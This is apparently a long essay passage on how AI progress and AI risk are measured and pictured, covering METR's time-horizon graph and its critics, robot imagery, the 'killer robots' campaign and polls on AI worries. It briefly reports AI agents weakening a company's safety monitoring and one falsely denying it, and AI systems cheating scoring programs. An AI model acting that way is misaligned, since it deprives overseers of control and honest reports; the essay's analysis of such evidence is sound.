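Some of the faster growth comes from the change in tasks. On the expanded set, METR's estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which makes the line steeper. But the original tasks also show faster growth in recent years. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

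Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, AI reaches month-long tasks in early 2028. If it doubles every 131 days, AI does so in mid-2027, and if every 89 days, in January 2027.

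Even forecasters who know the graph well have found it hard to keep up. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had already achieved more than a third of the predicted increase.

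By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. In May 2026 it added the last point to its graph, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

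The November update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article wrongly states that the original graph showed a doubling every four months; that figure came later.

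### Axes, success rates and error bars

The graph looks very different on a linear axis, where each centimetre adds the same number of hours, and on a logarithmic one, where each centimetre multiplies the hours by the same factor. This table shows how high five points would stand on a chart that ends at 12 hours and starts at zero on the linear axis or one minute on the logarithmic one.

| System | Time horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
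|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 0.5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 1 hour | 8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 30% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 44% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the line looks nearly flat for two years and then rises steeply, with more than half of the rise in the last three months. Someone who saw only that version would think of a hockey stick and might conclude that AI progress had suddenly accelerated. The logarithmic version shows steady progress since 2023. Both are accurate, as were both of Jonathan Shanklin's drafts of the ozone graph, but the linear one is more alarming.

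The required success rate matters as much as the axis. People who hand over an important job usually want it done right more than half the time, and the horizon at 80 per cent success is much shorter than at 50 per cent. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, gives 25 minutes at 80 per cent and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a summary by METR that puts the best public systems in early 2026 at about 12 hours at 50 per cent and an hour and a half at 80 per cent. A newspaper could therefore describe the same AI as capable of a day and a half of office work or of an hour and a half.

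METR has found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at very similar rates, so using the stricter standard moves the forecast dates later without slowing the trend. An eightfold gap is three doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 131 days, the 80 per cent line reaches any given length about 13 months after the 50 per cent line. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent success because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

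The estimates for the newest systems are also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. This looks like a moderately long error bar on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the bar would be five times as long as the distance from zero to the estimate, and people might notice it before the trend.

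The intervals are wide because METR has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system fails, and the best systems now complete most of the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26. Timing more tasks would be slow and expensive because METR would have to pay several experts to spend days on each one, and some of the experts would fail.

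### What the hours mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, but many people think they measure how long an AI can work without help. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), for instance, describes METR's method as a way to measure "how long AI systems could work on their own", a reading METR rejects on its own page. A slow system could run all night without completing anything. An AI that does complete a task is typically several times faster than a person, so a system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

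An AI also cannot get a long time horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It counts tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The hours on the graph also measure how long a task takes a newcomer. METR gives people the same instructions as the AI and no background, so it compares these people to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work, much of which also involves dealing with colleagues and unwritten goals.

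Even careful writers can overstate what the graph shows. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg correctly labels his version as showing 50 per cent success, but then summarises it as the length of work that AI "can complete reliably", even though a system that fails half the time is not reliable.

METR's staff have tried to correct such mistakes. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark that Derek Thompson quotes in his list of myths about it. The graph is attractive because everyone knows what an hour of work is, while most AI tests produce a score that means nothing to outsiders. But the familiar unit also makes the mistakes hard to avoid, because people who read "12 hours" on a graph about AI naturally picture a machine working for 12 hours.

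### Does the graph describe real work?

Some critics accept what the graph measures but doubt that we can learn much from it about ordinary jobs. The harshest attack was the researcher Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. Kwa and colleagues had rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test, and no AI system succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin argued that this should have been the main result, and that the graph would have had far less impact if METR had publicised those figures instead.

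METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones. It also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of having a program check it. But the figures Witkin used come from systems that are now old, and a low success rate can still rise quickly. His point is stronger against reading the graph as a forecast for jobs in general than against using it to compare AI systems.

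AI companies may also be improving their systems fastest at the kind of work that METR tests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer could score every task in METR's set automatically, and that reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI practises and is rewarded for success, works best on such tasks.

Evidence from inside AI companies supports this concern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam credited METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it.

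His comparison has weaknesses too. He estimated the longer horizons from Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. One objection he discusses is that some tasks in real work may be impossible. If 15 per cent of requests cannot succeed because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other, an AI would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its measured horizon could then be very short even if it were good at all the tasks that can be done. But real office work includes impossible requests, and an employer would care about them.

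METR also ran an experiment in which experienced developers could use AI tools on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that METR later estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent. Measurements of time saved can therefore be much less striking than a graph of task length.

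Two other critics, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in ability could produce a large jump in time horizon for a system in that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic axis. They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted a direct estimate of each system's ability instead of its time horizon, it followed METR's original line almost exactly.

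The task lengths are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they would if it also counted people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raised time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It would change more if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

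AI systems also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for this and correct the scores. Metavert reports that the reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The true share could be higher, because skilful cheating is hard to detect.

Together, the re-analyses support the slope of the line much better than the height of any one point. The dispute over the hockey stick ended similarly, with the graph's overall shape better supported than its estimate for any single year. But researchers could check the hockey stick against many other records of past temperature, while there are few independent measurements of how AI performs on tasks that take people days.

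### A graph for investors and for people who fear AI

The time-horizon graph has reached a wide audience for something so technical. An interview with METR's co-founder Beth Barnes was titled *The most important graph in AI right now*. The Star's article described Wall Street investors studying the graph for signs that the boom was speeding up or fading, and said it was only a slight exaggeration that the graph was "holding up the global stock market". According to a summary of *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of the financial podcast Odd Lots, investors widely use the graph as an argument for buying AI shares.

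That is plausible, but there is no good way to tell how much investment the graph caused. AI companies had customers, revenue and many other test results to show investors. A fund manager who had already decided to buy could also use the graph to justify the decision.

Forecasters use the graph in more detail, and not always to predict faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. Its author thought the pace would probably slow but still took it as a sign that AI able to do most human work might be about three years away. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by then. It was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.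 One reader of tdo's notes used GPT-5's score as evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

A famous picture of a polar bear could hardly have changed anyone's forecast in this way. METR adds whatever it measures, so the graph can disappoint people who expect an explosion as well as alarm those who expect nothing. In this respect it resembles the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the air. Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, argues that measurement often leads to regulation by making a problem visible and holding people accountable. Nguyen and Fithian report that he compares METR's graph to the Keeling Curve.

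A longer time horizon does no harm in itself, unlike a rise in carbon dioxide, which traps heat, so the comparison between them is limited. The graph measures what AI can do, not accidents, misuse or loss of control. An investor can see profit in the same rising line that a campaigner sees as a danger. The ozone graph was less ambiguous because nobody hoped to profit from ozone loss.

Concluding from the graph that AI is dangerous requires a further argument. The one that worries METR most is that AI able to do very long programming tasks could take over AI research and build better AI, which would build still better AI, until it far surpassed people. The graph is relevant to the first step but does not show that the others would follow, or that the result would be harmful. When the New York Times reporter asked METR's researchers, who knew the graph as well as anyone, how likely such an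 "intelligence explosion" was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1 per cent to around 10 per cent.

In November 2026 METR estimated that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, a measure closer to the feared process than the time horizons are. Newsroom America reports that the estimate set off fears of runaway self-improvement. In Slovic's terms it had high signal value, because it suggested that something new and poorly controlled had begun. But METR published it with heavy redactions. Naam says Anthropic insisted on removing the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate as they can check the time horizons.

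### From the graph to a law

Nguyen and Fithian make the strongest claim about the graph's political effect. They write that it helped start the campaign to slow AI development before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. They name two people involved, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The claim appears in passing in the introduction to a statistical paper, and they cite no speech or document to support it.

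In March of that year, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did propose a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The draft's first finding is that "leading experts and industry leaders" have warned of catastrophe. In his office's announcement, Sanders called the "scale, scope and speed" of the change unprecedented and objected to letting a few billionaires decide the future.

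METR measures how quickly AI is improving, and its graph may have influenced the experts whose warnings Sanders repeated. But he could have learned that AI was improving quickly from using it or from talking to almost anyone in the industry, and anger at billionaires doesn't depend on the graph. The link between the graph and Sanders's position is weaker than the link between the comet and the asteroid search, which NASA's planners acknowledged.

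The graph could enter law more directly if officials required extra safety tests for any system whose time horizon exceeded a set length. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the exact value, because it matters little whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That advice is sensible for planning, but a legal trigger needs an exact value. If the limit were 24 hours, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, could fall on either side of it, and its maker would have good reason to contest the result.

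A long time horizon is a goal for AI companies, which compete to have the highest point on the graph. Steinhardt's example of successful measurement instead revealed a problem to fix. Infrared imaging from space showed which oil and gas operations were leaking methane, so an inspector could point to a leak and its owner could repair it. The European Union went on to require satellite-verified standards for the fossil fuels it imports.

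## What AI risk has and lacks in images and names

Investors and forecasters may think of METR's graph when they worry about AI, but most other people probably think of a robot from a film. Films showed murderous machines decades before anyone had an AI system worth measuring, whereas scientists measured the ozone loss before anyone mapped it. AI risk already has plenty of images, and people disagree about whether they help or hinder.

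### Robots from films

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking or learning, 25 per cent mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy".

The researchers also showed people eight statements about what AI might do, half of them hopes and half fears. The answers to four of the statements show that worry is only loosely related to familiarity.

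| What AI might do | Had heard this | Were concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to each other | 20% | 51% | 18% |

Only a fifth of people had heard that AI might replace human company by pleasing people too well, but the idea worried as many people as the threat to jobs did. Evidently, a story can worry people who haven't heard it before. However, the researchers admit that their wording of the two fears overlapped.

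Cave and colleagues use the name "uprising" for the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, but their statement of it did not mention robots or violence. Someone could agree with it while thinking of chess, so the 44 per cent who had heard it did not necessarily have *The Terminator* in mind. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, and two of them named that film. Others may also have got ideas from films, but nobody asked them where their ideas came from.

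A machine with a body may still be easier to fear. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports a Royal Society survey in which Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Films could explain this, but so could common sense, because a car can run someone over. Cave and colleagues worry that the robot image draws attention to "gun-toting killer robots" and away from harms such as biased computer decisions.

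### Glowing brains and white robots

News organisations add to the supply of robot pictures. *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (Chubb and Çetin, 2022) lists the usual stock images, which include white humanoid robots, glowing brains, outstretched robot hands and blue backgrounds. A researcher interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* explains that journalists choose these images because photo libraries offer little else. As a result, a story about a chatbot, which has no body, often appears under a photograph of a robot.

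Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit project that wants to replace these pictures, argues that they set unrealistic expectations, may spread fear and "mask the accountability of the humans" who build AI. The last fault matters most for politics, because a law has to apply to somebody. NASA's ozone maps had the same fault, because they left out the countries and companies that emitted CFCs.

The critics are more confident about these effects than the evidence warrants. The project's guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), came out of a year of workshops and discussions with more than 100 experts, according to the project's summary, but the experts' opinions do not show how the pictures affect readers. Kanta Dihal also co-wrote the 2019 survey, so the two works are not independent. Researchers could test the claim by giving people the same article with a picture of a robot,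 a photograph of a data centre or no picture.

Supporters of the project have begun to make alternatives. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes a scheme to create new pictures from old ones in museum and library collections. The new pictures may well be more accurate, but their makers want to inform readers about AI in general, and an accurate picture of a data centre is unlikely to make anyone fear losing control of a machine.

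Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work in campaigning and communications, think fiction has hurt warnings about AI catastrophe in particular (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They write that films help audiences imagine losing control of AI but also make the danger seem to belong with superhero villains. Novels and bad films probably made asteroids easier to laugh at in the same way.

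Fiction can also help. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with drawing public attention to the issue. They think it succeeded because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions still remembered the bombing of their own cities. A film about AI has no comparable memories to draw on.

Some of the best-known dismissals of AI risk do not depend on films or newspaper pictures of robots. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the *Washington Post* described the risk as purely hypothetical and based on thought experiments. Their complaint was that nobody had good evidence. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes both to criticise them.

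Vivid stories can also mislead experts, through the availability heuristic. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books about superintelligence contain "wonderful stories", which make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

### "Rogue AI" and "superintelligence"

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The word conveys how capable the system is but gives no reason to expect harm, so a company can use it to describe its goal and a campaigner can use it to describe a threat. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) places superintelligence among the "strong" narratives about AI, which critics find too speculative, and contrasts these with "weak" narratives about particular uses, such as reading medical scans.

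"Rogue AI" does suggest harm. As with a rogue elephant or a rogue officer, anyone can understand that something has escaped control. But the phrase also implies that the system has a will of its own, which misleads people when it has only misread its instructions. The ozone "shield" was a better bridging metaphor because it explained how the harm happens, while neither AI label explains why a capable machine would hurt anyone.

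Other labels signal what the speaker thinks of the danger. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced her experiments on AI risk messages, she called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom", a label that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, used the plainer terms "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI in a survey of Americans.

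There is much less evidence about the effects of these names than about the effects of "global warming" and competing terms. The climate experiments suggest that a new label has little effect once people have firm opinions. Many people have not yet formed an opinion about AI systems that disobey, so the choice between "rogue AI" and "software fault" could matter more, but that is a guess.

### Killer robots

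Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, deliberately borrowed the film robot. They call the weapons "killer robots" and their coalition Stop Killer Robots. People can tell at once from the name what the danger is and what the campaign wants, and journalists have adopted it. In November 2026, Euronews published *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026), and Travers (2026) discussed the treaty talks in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, which has a stock illustration with the file name "killer-robots-army".

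The name also made people think of *The Terminator*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official assured him that, according to the department's experts, autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead that they would be weapons of mass destruction. An attack with tens of thousands of remotely piloted drones is impractical because each drone needs a pilot, but if software chooses the targets, one person can launch as many as he can buy.

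Russell concluded that he and his colleagues were failing to explain the danger and that a film would make it clear. *Slaughterbots*, which runs just under eight minutes, came out in November 2017 with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a company boss shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge, and it attacks a mannequin on stage. Terrorists then obtain the weapons and carry out massacres around the world. The team considered 10 or 15 names for the weapon and wanted to avoid "drone", partly because American officials did not want their piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks.

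The film's images came before any measurement. Nobody had recorded an attack like those it shows, and the production team created even the drone in the boss's hand by computer. Viewers can check a film like this only against its assumptions, whereas they can check an ozone map against the readings behind it.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) think tank, did so a month later. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody would have an effective defence, governments could not keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could organise huge attacks. He called these assumptions questionable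 at best and "completely fanciful" at worst.

Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence, and that a wartime crash programme could probably build the weapons in under two years. He also thought a treaty could work even if it did not stop terrorists from building a few. Someone with only a few dozen drones could have people pilot them, so a ban mainly has to prevent mass production. He pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention prevents mass production of poisons whose recipes are on the internet.

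The two sides agreed on more than was apparent from their argument. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how governments and other institutions will react. He also reported there that several armed groups had launched mass drone attacks in the previous few weeks. The attacks made his doubts about what terrorists could organise look weaker, though they did not show that terrorists could get autonomous weapons.

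Scharre's main objection applies to any deliberately made icon. Skilful production can keep an audience from noticing weak steps in the reasoning. People who later learn of them may reject the sound part of the warning too, much as critics of the hockey stick hoped that one faulty graph would discredit climate science. When Jones (2021) introduced a sequel to the film for the Future of Life Institute in *Special Newsletter*, he acknowledged that some people had found the original unrealistic.

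Wright, an academic who belongs to a group that wants to control armed robots, defended the film against the charge of scaremongering in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* The best reply to that charge is Russell's story about the official. People who didn't understand autonomous weapons already had an inaccurate picture of them from the cinema, and the film gave them something closer to what worried the experts. This reply is convincing for the point about numbers, which follows from how software works. It is much weaker for the massacres, which depend on governments failing in several ways at once. A viewer cannot easily tell which parts of the film are based on engineering and which are guesses about politics.

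### Nine years of treaty talks

CNAS reported that the film had more than 2 million views within about six weeks. According to the director's page, *Viral Short*, the campaign showed it at an event during the United Nations talks on certain conventional weapons. But an expert group had begun formal talks that month regardless of the film, and agreed only to continue them. Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years below 50%.

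On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 member states again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave the experts two more years, until the end of 2028, to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Russell's ten years will end before the drafting period does.

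Public opinion had little chance to affect this result, because the convention works by consensus and a single government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. In 2017, Russell had named Russia as the most likely obstacle. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. In the ozone talks, by contrast, the United States pushed for limits even though it was a major producer of CFCs.

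The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned a week earlier that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The name and the film may have helped keep the subject under discussion for so long, but the governments that opposed a treaty in 2026 had military reasons that a better image would not have removed.

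### Evidence made of text

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Nearly all the evidence of misalignment is in text logs, test scores and reports by AI companies. In October 2026, for example, ABC News reported that two of OpenAI's AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

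A photographer covering this story could take a picture of a screen full of words or the building that houses the computers. No single line on the screen looks alarming, so to see what went wrong, someone has to compare the instructions with what the agent did, and what it did with what it reported.

An artist could draw a robot sabotaging a camera, but the drawing would suggest that the machine meant to escape supervision, when the log may show only that it tried too hard to finish its task. By contrast, a dark patch on an ozone map shows a low reading whatever the cause, so scientists could publish the map while they were still arguing about the chemistry.

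Test scores are easier to draw, but they mean little without much explanation. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Suppose a company reports 5 cases of serious misbehaviour one year and 20 the next, while its agents' tasks rise from 1 million to 10 million. A graph of cases would show a fourfold increase, although the rate had fallen from 5 per million tasks to 2. Better monitoring could also raise the count without any change in behaviour.

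The public knows little about this evidence, and far more people probably know what Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, did. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half of Americans correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down.

### Waiting for an alarm

Some people think only a disaster will make the danger real to the public. A reader of the forum LessWrong imagined an AI program attacking a nuclear power station and called it an "AI Chernobyl", in a comment on an essay that argues against waiting for any such event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would not know when AI as capable as humans in every area was close.

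He starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each student didn't want to look frightened, saw that the others seemed calm and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

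Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by solving this social problem. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire. On this view, an icon such as the ozone map may matter more because it makes worrying in public respectable than because of what it teaches people. That would help explain why Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades speed up as more people speak.

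He then argues that AI will produce warning signs but never a fire alarm, because people can always explain away a new achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had advanced, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. He concludes that people should begin safety work without waiting for a sign that everybody accepts. A vivid image would not be such a sign, since people could argue about what it showed.

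Later events suggest he was too pessimistic about what people would feel able to say. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Although it contained no picture or new data, it showed everyone that serious people were worried, which is what Yudkowsky thinks an alarm does. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. The statement may have contributed, but so may ChatGPT, which had amazed the public a few months earlier.

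The statement seems to have done less to interest the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" remained very low after it, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025. The latter rose when newspapers reported teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots, especially that of Adam Raine, which led to a lawsuit. People could picture one boy and his parents more easily than the end of humanity. Searches measure only curiosity, however, and the news could have prompted them even if few readers changed their minds about the law.

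### Widespread concern

Polls suggest that people worry about AI even without vivid images of its risks. In 2016, 36 per cent of Britons thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and more than half expected it to harm them, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports. In a Fox News poll that January, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 59 per cent thought AI was moving too fast.

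Survey answers depend on the question. Half of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity, but the question was about AI developed "without proper safeguards", which makes it easy to agree. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 per cent were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, while 45 per cent were not. More than 80 per cent were concerned about misinformation and privacy.

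People worry most about consequences they can see around them. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026), and only 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier (Gallup, 2026). RealClearPolling describes another poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts (24 per cent) and lost jobs (21 per cent).

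Data centres may be the nearest thing AI has to a physical image. Neighbours can photograph them, hear them and see their effect on electricity bills. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49 per cent opposed in a survey at about the same time, but its survey offered a neutral option, which 30 per cent chose. This opposition may help to explain why Senator Sanders's bill to slow AI was a ban on new data centres. But building a data centre elsewhere would satisfy someone who objects to the noise without making the AI any safer.

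Many people worry about AI but rank other problems higher. In various polls, about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of it. But when Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public agrees with a policy but gives it low priority, officials and lobbyists decide what happens. If so, the task is to make AI a higher priority for the public, and more frightening pictures may not do that.

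### Tests of messages about AI

To find out what might, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and the risk of extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last overall.

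The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if they all persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, and a single badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. The same could have happened to the extinction theme. Trippenbach and colleagues had also found in discussion groups that people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and instead thought they should retrain. A message can therefore seem compelling without leading anyone to contact a politician.

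Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether messages about AI change people's beliefs. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and false information, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

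A few catastrophe headlines without pictures raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after the same adjustment and did not recur in the third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.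 Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

Neither study tested pictures or followed people long enough to see whether they voted or campaigned differently. Together they suggest that warnings of extinction can shift beliefs a little, but that people find warnings about work and children more compelling.

### AI beside the older cases

AI risk also lacks several things, other than an image, that the ozone hole, the asteroid hazard and past temperatures had. The table compares these older cases with the danger of misaligned AI and excludes autonomous weapons.

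| | Ozone hole | Jupiter and asteroids | Hockey stick | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed quantity | Ozone overhead, in Dobson units | Number of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km | Average temperature | None for danger; time horizons measure ability |
| A normal baseline | About 300 DU in an Antarctic spring in the 1950s | One large impact in about 100,000 years | Estimates back to the year 1000 | None |
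| A picture of the whole | Satellite map | Scars on another planet | Graph for the Northern Hemisphere | Robots from fiction |
| An independent second record | Ground stations and satellites | Moon craters and telescope counts | Thermometers and later reconstructions | Little, because companies hold most logs |
| A consequence people can feel | Risk of skin cancer | Hardly any before the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor | Warming too slow to notice easily | Jobs, bills and harm to children, but not loss of control |
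| A named cause with a remedy | CFCs, with substitutes on the way | Asteroids and comets, with a cheap search | Fossil fuels, not shown on the graph and costly to replace | Disputed causes and no agreed remedy |

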